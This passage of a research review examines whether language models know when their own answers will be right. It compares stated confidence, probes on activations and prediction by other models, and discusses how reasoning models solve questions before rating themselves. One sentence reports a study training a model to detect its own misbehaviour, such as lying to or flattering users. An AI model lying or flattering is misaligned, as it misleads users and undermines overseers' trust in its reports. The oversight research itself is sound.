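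The classifier that used the explanation did better than the model's own confidence in four of the seven rows. In the fullest version of the classifier, which also used the model's attempted answer, the length of the explanation carried the most weight, and longer explanations predicted wrong answers. So the text a model writes while judging itself can contain information that its final yes or no doesn't reflect.

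But the classifier had an advantage, because it learned from graded answers to other questions in the same benchmark, while the model had no feedback. Moran and Whiting also trained a classifier on the explanations from one benchmark and tested it on another. It kept much of its accuracy between the two mathematics benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68, but did little better than chance between mathematics and factual or legal questions. An operator would therefore need graded examples from a similar task, and could also use them to recalibrate the model's own confidence.

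### Abstention by one model and comparison between models

Abstention can work even if a model's confidence reflects only the question, and the predictor table from Moran and Whiting suggests that it often can. In six of the seven rows, the model's confidence predicted its own success better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.73.

Suppose a model gets half its questions right and says yes to 73% of those and to 27% of the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.73. If the system answers only when the model says yes, it answers half the questions, and its accuracy on them rises substantially, from 50% to 73%. With an AUROC of 0.59, the same calculation gives a small rise, to 59%.

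The average of all models would often be a better filter, but it requires querying up to 20 models for every question. Getting a single model's confidence takes one extra reply, or 20 if the operator samples as Moran and Whiting did.

LegalBench is the exception. Gemini 2.0 Flash's AUROC of 0.474 means that withholding its less confident answers would have removed errors no better than withholding answers at random. The classifier that saw only the question reached 0.662, so the questions did contain some information about which answers would be wrong. Operators can't assume that confidence will help them decide which answers to withhold on a new kind of task, and the table covers only one or two models per benchmark.

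Stated confidence is much less useful for comparing models. Outside MATH, the matched-accuracy test gives an operator no reason to trust the more confident of two equally accurate models over the other.

### How far the finding extends

The yes/no format limits the conclusion. If one model would have stated 95% and another 60%, both probably say yes, and the pairwise test counts them as equally confident. Real routers usually compare percentages, so the test could miss a self-specific signal in the degree of confidence. Moran and Whiting chose the format because models from different developers use percentage scales differently, and because not every developer releases token probabilities. They used repeated sampling only in the predictor table, not in the pairwise test. The yes/no format may lose little information, since models use few distinct percentages and GPT-4o's percentages added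 little to its yes/no choices in Kumaran's tests, but we can't tell from this study.

The factor analysis also assumes that the hidden scores are normally distributed. *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (2024) reports that standard estimates of this kind of correlation are highly sensitive to violations of that assumption. On Omni-MATH and SciCode, some factors had a negative estimated share of the variation, which is impossible for real variation. Moran and Whiting interpret this as a sign that the assumption fails, and treat the factor results for MATH, Omni-MATH and SciCode as exploratory.

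Debelak and Tran (2016) point out in *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* that negative values can also arise because each correlation in the table comes from a different pair of yes-rates. They note that, whatever the cause, the remaining factors can no longer be read as shares of variation explained. The 36% for Omni-MATH and 37% for SciCode in the factor table therefore mean little. The case against routing doesn't depend on the normality assumption, because the pairwise comparison and the predictor table don't use it.

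Ambiguous questions are a more serious problem, and Moran and Whiting acknowledge that removing the context probably made it worse. A SQuAD question written for a particular passage may not identify its subject without that passage. MMLU-Pro questions often rely on their answer options in the same way. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had people check whether questions from MMLU-Pro and another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer. Fewer than half of the questions passed.

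When a question has several reasonable answers, a model can know the subject well and still be marked wrong. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested six measures of uncertainty based on models' outputs and found that they predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. The study did not include stated confidence, but the same grading problem would affect it.

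Ambiguous questions are also likely to split the models, since each may settle on a different reading. Selecting disputed questions therefore probably selects ambiguous ones, which would push tau towards zero even if the models had some self-knowledge. This can't easily explain the average tau of 0.025 on Omni-MATH, because only a worked solution was removed from those problems, and it should not be needed to understand what they ask.

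Different models may also respond similarly to flawed wording. *HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired faulty questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the average confidence of every model tested rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points. Bad wording is a useful cue for lower confidence, but the same cue is available to other models.

Other methods have found more self-knowledge. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models play a game in which they either answered a question or delegated it to a teammate whose record they had seen. Ackerman then measured how closely these choices correlated with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test. The analysis controlled for topic, question length and other signs of difficulty, including human difficulty ratings where available. Many models' choices still correlated significantly with their earlier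 results, although the strongest partial correlation among 17 models and four question sets was only 0.3.

This doesn't contradict Moran and Whiting, because Ackerman's controls cover how hard a question looks but not how hard it is for other models. If several models lack the same obscure fact and all delegate the question, each shows self-knowledge by Ackerman's measure without showing a self-specific signal. Stronger evidence for such a signal comes from models' internal activations, where Ashuach and colleagues found a small one on disputed factual questions but none in mathematics.

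Ackerman also found that newer models generally did better, so Moran and Whiting's results may already be out of date. Their data collection ended in April 2026, and the predictor table relies mostly on models from 2024. There is little evidence on later models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on judging which of several texts a teenager had written. Only Claude Fable 5's confidence was significantly higher when it was right, and the correlation was only 0.12.

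The models' average confidence in that study ranged from 62% to 88%, and stated confidence predicted which model had given the answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Moran and Whiting found a similar pattern in the older models. Those that answered yes more often than others on one benchmark tended to do so on the rest, and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

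## Comparing self-prediction with prediction by another model

Having two models predict the same thing is a more direct way to look for private information than the studies in the previous section, which mostly examined what models write about their own abilities. If model A has information about its own correctness that model B lacks, A should be better than B at predicting which questions A will get right. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets this standard for self-knowledge in general, requiring a model with privileged access to its own state to outperform another model that has the same external information.

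A single comparison isn't enough, because B may simply be a better or worse predictor than A. A fair test also has both models predict B's correctness. Let S(P→T) be the AUROC when model P predicts the correctness of model T. The average self-advantage is

½ × [(S(A→A) − S(B→A)) + (S(B→B) − S(A→B))].

Suppose B scores 0.05 higher than A whichever model it predicts. That lowers A's advantage in predicting itself by 0.05 and raises B's by 0.05, so B's general skill cancels out when the two are combined. If neither model has private information about itself, the combined result should be close to zero.

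### Llama and Qwen predicting each other

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026, first posted in September 2025) ran this test on Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open models of similar size. Both models answered questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test that MMLU-Pro extends, and another model graded their answers against the key. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on about 10,000 graded results. In separate runs, each model learned to reply "yes" or "no" to whether Llama's answer was right and to whether Qwen's was. The researchers tested the models on about 3,500 other questions. The score was the probability of the token "yes", not a stated confidence.

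In one version the predictor saw the question and the response. In the other it saw only the question.

| Model being predicted | Predictor | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
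| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

With the answers visible, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen can often work out the answer itself and compare it with Llama's, which takes no special knowledge of Llama. In the treaty example, the expensive model can spot the cheap model's wrong year if it knows the right one. When the answer is hidden, neither model can check it, so both have to predict in advance, from the question alone, whether Llama will get it right.

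Once the answer was hidden, Llama had no advantage in predicting itself, with an accuracy of 77.6% against Qwen's 78.2%. These accuracies are weak evidence because always predicting "yes" would have scored about 78.3%. The AUROCs are more informative and also nearly equal, at 0.747 and 0.753.

Qwen predicted itself somewhat better than Llama predicted it, and the formula above gives an average self-advantage of 0.0125 for this pair. Xiao and colleagues also published AUROCs measured with answers hidden for two pairs of smaller models, and the same formula gives 0.009 and 0.005. All three values are positive, but two training runs in which Qwen2.5-7B predicted itself differed by 0.011. The results therefore rule out a large self-advantage on these questions, but not one of about 0.01.

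When the predicting model could see the answers, the average self-advantage was slightly negative, at about −0.015 in both pairs with published AUROCs. Similarly, in a test of five smaller models without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, but its AUROC was lower for its own answers (0.794) than for the other models' (0.819 to 0.844). One would expect this if a model reviewing its own answer tends to repeat the mistake behind it.

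### A predictor trained on eight models' records

If a model has little advantage in predicting itself, one predictor could work for many models. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded MMLU answers from eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The predictor received the answering model's name, the question and the full response.

| Model being predicted | Source of the score | ECE | AUROC |
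|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B's own probability of "yes" | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Llama3-70B | Eight-model predictor | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Gemma3-27B | Confidence stated by Qwen3-8B | 0.160 | 0.738 |
| Gemma3-27B | Eight-model predictor | 0.029 | 0.865 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Confidence stated by Qwen3-8B | 0.160 | 0.805 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Eight-model predictor | 0.023 | 0.890 |

The predictor was far better than stated confidence on both measures, but the stated confidence came from Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, rating answers that Gemma and Llama had written. The table therefore shows how much Qwen3-8B gained from the graded records, not how the predictor compares with the confidence that Gemma or Llama would state about their own answers.

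Predictors trained on the records of several models did better than predictors trained on one model's record. When Xiao and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the eight models, with the same total amount of data and training, the average AUROC was 0.825, against 0.866 for the shared predictor. Qwen3-8B even predicted its own correctness better after training on all eight records (0.867) than after training only on its own (0.835). On Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, the shared predictor reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

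The predictor's inputs help explain why it transfers so well. For Llama3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.781 from the question alone, 0.852 with the letter of the chosen answer added, and 0.890 with the full response. Much of its success therefore came from checking answers and from the way models word them. Removing the model's name from the version given the letter but not the full response lowered the AUROC by 0.005, so the predictor needed very little information about which model it was judging.

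### Questions on which the models differ

Ashuach and colleagues argue that tests like this can fail to detect private information. The models they studied succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions. Suppose B's activations show perfectly whether B will get a factual question right. A predictor could use them to forecast A's results with about 80% accuracy, without any information about A. B's private information would substitute for A's, so A would seem to have no advantage in predicting its own results.

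MMLU is a particularly poor benchmark for testing whether a model can predict its own accuracy better than another model can. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) estimated that, after allowing for measurement noise, only about 4% of the variation in models' accuracy across MMLU subjects was specific to each model. Even perfect self-knowledge would therefore add little to a forecast based on other models' results.

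Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at disputed questions. They recorded activations in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. For each target model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations, and the others used the activations of outsiders reading the same question. The outsiders were the other two models and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't answer questions.

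The researchers trained the probes on all kinds of questions but tested them only on disputed ones, where exactly one of the two models is right. If they had trained the probes only on disputed questions, a probe could have detected signs that the outside model was right and predicted the opposite for the model being probed.

Across all questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's. On disputed questions, they did better than the best other model's activations in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5%, but they had no advantage on mathematics.

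The 5% is neither a gain in accuracy nor a gain of 0.05 in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that a model's own activations close:

(own AUROC − best outsider's AUROC) / (1 − best outsider's AUROC).

A repeat of the test added a larger outside model, Qwen3-32B. The three smaller models' own activations had AUROCs 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best outside model's, and seven of the nine gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was Gemma's on a set of trivia questions. The best outside model's AUROC there was about 0.50, so the gain was about 6.8% of the possible improvement. Qwen3-32B itself had a significant advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

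These gains are small, and the reported figures imply that a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on disputed factual questions. These AUROCs are averages over layers, including early ones that contain little relevant information. At the best single layer, the gains were between 0.03 and 0.08.

The test also puts the outsiders at a disadvantage. A probe that has learned to use signs of the outsider's own success will be wrong on disputed questions, where the outsider succeeds only when the target fails. On one dataset, the best outsider's AUROC for Gemma was about 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Part of the 5% may therefore reflect this disadvantage rather than information that the target's activations add. But the disadvantage could arise only if the outsider's activations contained information specific to the outsider, which would also be a kind of private information.

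The advantage on facts was near zero in the early layers and appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the later activations may reflect whether this particular model has retrieved the fact from memory. The probes also relied heavily on a simpler signal, familiarity with the subject. When the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets.

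Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can read. Timing may also matter, because the probe reads the model's activations before the model has done the working that success depends on. The better evidence comes from MATH, which had at least 2,500 disputed problems for each pair of models, compared with 142 to 216 in the other mathematics dataset.

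### Whether private information fails to reach the words

Moran and Whiting found almost no self-specific signal in models' stated yes/no confidence. This finding and the result on disputed facts could both hold if a model's activations contain some private information that the model doesn't put into words. Cacioli similarly describes weak stated confidence as a "readout failure", in which the generated text doesn't faithfully transmit an internal signal. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, a probe did far better than stated confidence. That gap alone doesn't show that the missing information is private, because a probe on another model's activations might predict the same answers equally well.

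Even recent models' written self-predictions look generic. Blandfort and Pawar showed 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the exact MMLU questions they had answered and asked them to predict their own accuracy by subject. On average, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.43. When the prompt asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.40. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's results, at 0.62. But since only about 4% of the variation was specific to each model, this test could hardly have detected self-knowledge.

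A simpler explanation is that the private signal is too small to matter much, even if stated confidence reflects all of it. Suppose each of two models says yes to 53% of the disputed questions it gets right and 47% of those it gets wrong (an AUROC of 0.53), and their replies are otherwise independent. When only one model says yes, it is right about 56% of the time. In the 100-question example of the previous section, Moran and Whiting's average result on SQuAD corresponded to about 52%. A difference of that size could easily come from the choice of questions or models.

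The studies differ in several other ways.

| | Moran and Whiting | Xiao and colleagues | Ashuach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes/no reply | Probability of "yes" | Activations, read by a probe |
| Did the predictor learn from graded answers? | No | Yes, in the main tests | Yes |
| Models | 20 commercial and open models | Open models, 3 to 72 billion parameters | Open models, 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one of 32 billion |
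| Questions | Facts, academic subjects, law, mathematics and code | Mainly MMLU | Facts and mathematics |
| Separate result for disputed questions? | Yes | No | Yes |

The most important difference is probably that the probes learned from thousands of graded answers which activation patterns go with success, while Moran and Whiting's models had no feedback. A model could have useful information in its activations without having learned to connect it to the word "yes". Comparing words with activations therefore also compares untrained predictors with trained ones.

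Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuned models could use their own activations and had learned from graded answers, but they still predicted their own performance little or no better than other models did. However, the researchers scored all questions together, and Ashuach and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction when they scored questions that way, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

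A direct test would compare a model's stated confidence, a probe on its own activations, and a probe on another model's activations, using the same models and the same disputed questions throughout. If the model has private information that it doesn't express, the probe on its own activations should predict its results better than the probe on the other model's activations, but its stated confidence should not. To make the comparison fair to the other model, researchers could train a probe on both models' activations together and check whether it predicts better than a probe on the other model's activations alone.

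Researchers could then train the model to report the information in its activations, and train a second model on the same examples. If the first model then states more accurate confidence about its own disputed questions than the second does, it can put its private information into words. If the two do equally well, the training has probably taught both of them the first model's track record.

### The wider dispute over privileged self-knowledge

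Researchers also disagree about whether models have privileged knowledge of their behaviour in general. In February, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) published evidence that they do in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Models classified cases, such as patients with possible heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then used the explanations to predict the answers to slightly altered cases. A model's own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the predictors' errors, depending on its family. Explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer removed 28% to 33%. In August, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no advantage for self-prediction in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. After training on the same data, each model predicted the other's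 behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. An earlier study of the same two models had found an advantage on a narrower task, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile or may need more training data on varied tasks. Even a clear advantage could arise simply because models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself, according to an objection described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), published in November, reports the largest recent gap. Qwen3.6-27B was trained to answer general questions about its own behaviour, then tested on a different kind of question, whether it had misbehaved, for example by lying or flattering the user. It reached an average AUROC of 0.907, while two other models trained on the same data reached 0.684 and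 0.647.

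## When a reasoning model solves the question to state its confidence

Many of the self-prediction tests in the previous section measured a model's confidence before it had started working on the question. That is hard to guarantee with reasoning models. Suppose a developer asks one only whether it can solve the equation *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 = 0. In its chain of thought, the model tries *x* = 1 and finds that it works. It then divides the cubic by *x* − 1 and factors the quotient to get the roots 1, 2 and 3 before replying "yes".

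The reply is correct, but the model based it on an attempt it had already made, so it isn't a forecast. If the model had got stuck, it would probably have replied "no". The replies show only that the model can solve equations and sometimes notice when it fails, but a developer who saw nothing else might conclude that it can tell in advance which equations it can solve. In the notation used earlier, the prompt is meant to elicit P(correct | question), but the reply is closer to P(correct | question, reasoning, answer).

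### Calibration with and without reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence. The study compared six reasoning models with counterparts that share the same base models but don't reason at length. All had about 32 billion parameters, and each answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The prompt told the model to reason its way to an answer, assess its confidence in that answer, then choose one of ten phrases with stated probability ranges. The study therefore measured the confidence models stated after solving the question, as instructed.

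These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for four of the reasoning models and their counterparts.

| Base model | Version | Reasoning model? | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-Instruct | No | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen | Yes | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | OR1-Preview | Yes | 73.8% | 0.052 | 0.795 |
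| GLM-4-32B | GLM-4 | No | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| GLM-4-32B | GLM-Z1 | Yes | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | No | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | EXAONE-Deep | Yes | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 |

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did strictly better in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, but this count leaves out ECE for the four harder datasets. Including it adds a fourth exception: R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro was 0.105, worse than its counterpart's 0.094. The paper also prints identical figures for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, on all six datasets, so at least one set is probably a copying error. With those two models excluded and ECE included, the reasoning model did better on every measure in 20 of 24 combinations.

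For R1-Distill-Qwen, nearly all the improvement on TriviaQA was in calibration. Its ECE was a third of Qwen2.5-Instruct's, but its AUROC was only 0.013 higher, which is less than the variation of about 0.02 between resamples of the questions. Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the two classes around 85% and 95%, although it got only 72% right. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, but still rarely went below 55%. This change would help an operator who uses a fixed confidence threshold, but one who withholds the least confident fifth of the answers would gain very little.

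The main results, including that small gain in AUROC, came from runs in which the model chose its tokens without randomness. With the randomness its developers recommend, R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC averaged 0.767, slightly below its counterpart's 0.769, though its ECE was still much better at 0.070. Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower AUROC to the wider variety of confidence values, but variety lowers AUROC only if the finer distinctions in confidence don't match differences in correctness.

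GLM-Z1's AUROC rose by much more, from 0.675 to 0.777. Higher accuracy can't explain gains like this one, because GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions with a single clear answer (57% against 64%), but still had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

All three drops in AUROC occurred on multiple-choice questions. The non-reasoning models tended to state about 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the closest option and stated about 85%. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage, but it would still help an operator choose which answers to withhold.

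The improvement seems to come from the reasoning itself, not from anything special about models trained to reason. When the researchers showed GLM-4 three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%. Users can also switch Qwen3's reasoning on or off. In a separate run where models chose from phrases without numbers, switching it on lowered the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised the AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

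### What the chain of thought contributes

To find out which parts of the reasoning matter, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and asked it again for an answer and a confidence. In one version, they cut the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed the model's backtracking and the alternatives it had considered, leaving only a direct argument for the final answer.

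| Chain of thought | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Cutting the confidence assessment made little difference, so the benefit came from reasoning about the question. Removing the alternatives hurt calibration most, and on TriviaQA it left the ECE slightly worse than having no chain of thought. Accuracy hardly changed, at 73.1% against 72.7%. But GPT-4.1 produced the edited chain after the fact, leaving only arguments for the answer, and a model that reads only those will naturally become more confident. The result doesn't show what would happen if a model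 reasoned without considering alternatives of its own accord.

Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. This was because on TriviaQA it now stated either 95% or 65% confidence for almost every answer, and the 95% answers were mostly right. The hedges seem to have lowered confidence generally, including on many right answers.

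Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the amount of reasoning instead of its content. They used the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so the two studies support each other less than results from different models would. Their 270 questions came from five datasets and were almost all fact retrieval or mathematics. If the model finished reasoning before using a fixed budget of tokens, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, the software ended the reasoning, and the model gave its answer and its confidence as a percentage.

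They also measured how much ten short answers to the same question varied when sampled without reasoning. This is a form of sample agreement, and it used about the same number of tokens as a 200-token reasoning trace.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 39% | 0.56 |
| All 270 | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 55% | 0.72 |
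| All 270 | Spread of ten answers | 37% | 0.88 |
| Fact retrieval | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 |
| Fact retrieval | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 |
| Fact retrieval | Spread of ten answers | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Spread of ten answers | 25% | 0.86 |

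The fact-retrieval results are the most informative because reasoning barely improved the answers there, but it made the model's stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, accuracy also doubled, so the model was rating a different and better set of answers.

The AUROC of 0.56 for all questions is lower than the figure for mathematics or factual questions alone, which is the reverse of the pooling effect described earlier. Without reasoning, the model was probably too confident about mathematics compared with facts, although it got far fewer mathematics questions right. The pooled figure therefore understates how well its confidence distinguished the questions it got right from those it got wrong within each subject.

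These results suggest that this model's confidence is weak without reasoning and much better with it. Podolak and Verma go too far in concluding that the model has no direct access to its own uncertainty and must write out alternatives before it can state a useful confidence. An AUROC of 0.66 on facts is well short of 0.84, but it is above chance, and Yoon and colleagues measured 0.689 for the same model on TriviaQA with no chain of thought. Kumaran's work on Gemma 3 also found a stored assessment of the answer in a model that had not reasoned.

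To test whether the chain of thought contains the whole basis for the rating, Podolak and Verma gave the chain to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers considered there and predicted which one DeepSeek's model would give. The more evenly GPT-4o-mini spread its prediction over those answers, the lower the confidence score. At about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the confidence that DeepSeek's model stated itself.

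An outside reader can thus do about as well as the model, so the model doesn't need private knowledge to produce a rating of this quality. But the two scores often differed on particular questions (their correlation was only 0.57), so the reader did not simply reconstruct the model's rating. The prompt had also told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and its chains contain remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that", which the reader could use directly.

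Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (November 2026) examined how confidence relates to a model's decision to stop reasoning. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, they tested Qwen 3 32B, Olmo 3 32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on mathematics, science and general knowledge. They marked every sentence in which a model arrived at an answer and could plausibly have stopped. In 84% to 89% of the reasoning chains, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average.

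Most chains ended with the first answer they proposed, but Cheng and colleagues did not count tentative guesses such as "Maybe the answer is X". A model could raise and reject several of those without proposing a second answer. The finding therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that confidence summarises the alternatives a model has considered.

At each proposal, the researchers added the beginning of a sentence rating the model's confidence from 0 to 9 and read the probability of each digit. These ratings correlated at only 0.15 with whether the model stopped there. The highest possible correlation was about 0.59, because most proposals are not the last.

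The model's activations were more clearly linked to stopping. Cheng and colleagues made a steering vector from 100 high and 100 low ratings, much as Kumaran and colleagues had done for Gemma 3. Adding this vector after a proposal made the model less likely to continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But", and subtracting it had the opposite effect. When the researchers kept steering from a proposal in the middle of a chain, adding the vector shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average, and subtracting it added 2,511. Accuracy changed little, but when they steered from the start of the chain, Olmo's accuracy on the hard AIME mathematics problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%.

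So reasoning changes confidence, and a signal related to confidence can change how long a model reasons. If models tend to stop when that signal is high, their final ratings will bunch near the top of the scale, which would limit how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues note, however, that steering shows what the vector can do but not how much models rely on it without intervention. In some chains, the model also settled on an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem.

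### The exception on MATH

Moran and Whiting found that pairwise calibration persisted between models of similar accuracy on MATH, but not on the other benchmarks. To explain this, they separated models with dedicated reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, from those without it.

The signal came from pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model, which had a median tau of 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models or two non-reasoning models showed no significant signal. Moran and Whiting read the replies and found that the reasoning models were often solving the problem and then reporting whether they had succeeded.

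Nothing in the prompt told the models not to do this, and the explanation it requested gave even a model without a hidden chain of thought room for some working. To measure how often it happened, Moran and Whiting wrote a program that flags a reply as an inline solve if it has at least three of these five features:

- a phrase that announces a result, such as "therefore" or "we get"
- mathematical notation, such as superscripts or typesetting commands
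- a word for a computation, such as "substitute", "expand" or "simplify"
- numbered steps
- a length of more than 120 words

The program would flag a reply about the cubic equation that began "Substituting *x* = 1 into *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 gives 0" and went on to "therefore the roots are 1, 2 and 3". Because it requires three features, it would not flag a reply that merely mentions the type of problem, such as "This cubic has small whole-number coefficients, so I can probably factor it."

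The researchers had no labelled examples to test the program on. They read samples of flagged and unflagged replies and adjusted their judgement until the division seemed reasonable. They say the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models was large enough that further refinement was unnecessary. That may be true for comparing groups, but the error rate for single replies is still unknown. A model could also solve a problem in a hidden chain of thought and then write a short explanation with none of the five features.

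The program also works only for mathematics. In the treaty example, a model might write "It came into force in 1994, so yes", which answers the question but has none of the features the program looks for. The program therefore can't show whether models were also answering factual questions before rating themselves.

Moran and Whiting argue that their split of the pairs settles how to read the MATH result, because when both models can solve inline, the absence of a signal is "as expected if both are computing rather than introspecting". Inline solving doesn't generally predict this. Suppose two reasoning models attempt the same 100 problems inline, and each model's later attempts have the same outcomes. Both solve the same 85 and fail the same 5, and each solves 5 of the remaining 10 that the other misses. If each model recognises half of its failures and says no to those problems and yes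 to the rest, then on about five of the ten disputed problems only one model says yes, and that model is always right, so two models that were purely computing would show a clear signal.

The signal disappears if neither model recognises its failures, because both then say yes to everything. It could also be too small to detect, since two models that each got 95% of the 500 MATH problems right would differ on at most 50 of them. The null result between reasoning models is therefore consistent with inline solving only if the models usually mistake failed attempts for successes, or if the test had too few problems that only one model solved.

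Even without inline solving, tau will also be positive for a mixed pair if the reasoning model is stronger and answers yes more often, as in the earlier example of a strong and a weak model that rank the questions identically. The flat result at narrow accuracy gaps counts against this explanation. But Moran and Whiting split the pairs by accuracy gap and by training, but not by both at once, so it isn't clear whether mixed pairs of equal accuracy have the same tau of 0.129. They also inferred each model's training from public documents and may have misclassified some borderline models.

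The replies are better evidence than the split because some contain worked solutions, which show directly that the models solved problems inline. But inline solving may not account for the whole signal. Moran and Whiting found it in "a strong plurality" of the problems with high pairwise calibration, which need not be a majority. A stronger test would repeat the experiment on the same reasoning models with reasoning switched off. If inline solving explains the exception, the signal in mixed pairs should vanish.

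### Whether solving is a fair basis for confidence

Moran and Whiting's definition of self-knowledge excludes inline solving, but many users have no reason to care about the distinction. When the cheap model has answered the treaty question and the software must decide whether to return the answer, the best confidence estimate uses everything the attempt revealed. The model can reasonably raise or lower its confidence after checking the answer, trying another route or noticing a contradiction. Kale's mathematics results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are an example.

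Even a worked solution that someone else supplies can help. On MATH, Moran and Whiting also showed models a solution with the final answer removed, then asked the models that succeeded whether they could have managed without it. On disputed problems, the models' shared confidence correlated at 0.344 with their shared performance, compared with 0.000 when the researchers asked in advance. The factor results for MATH are exploratory, but MATH is the only one of the six benchmarks on which the correlation stayed that high.

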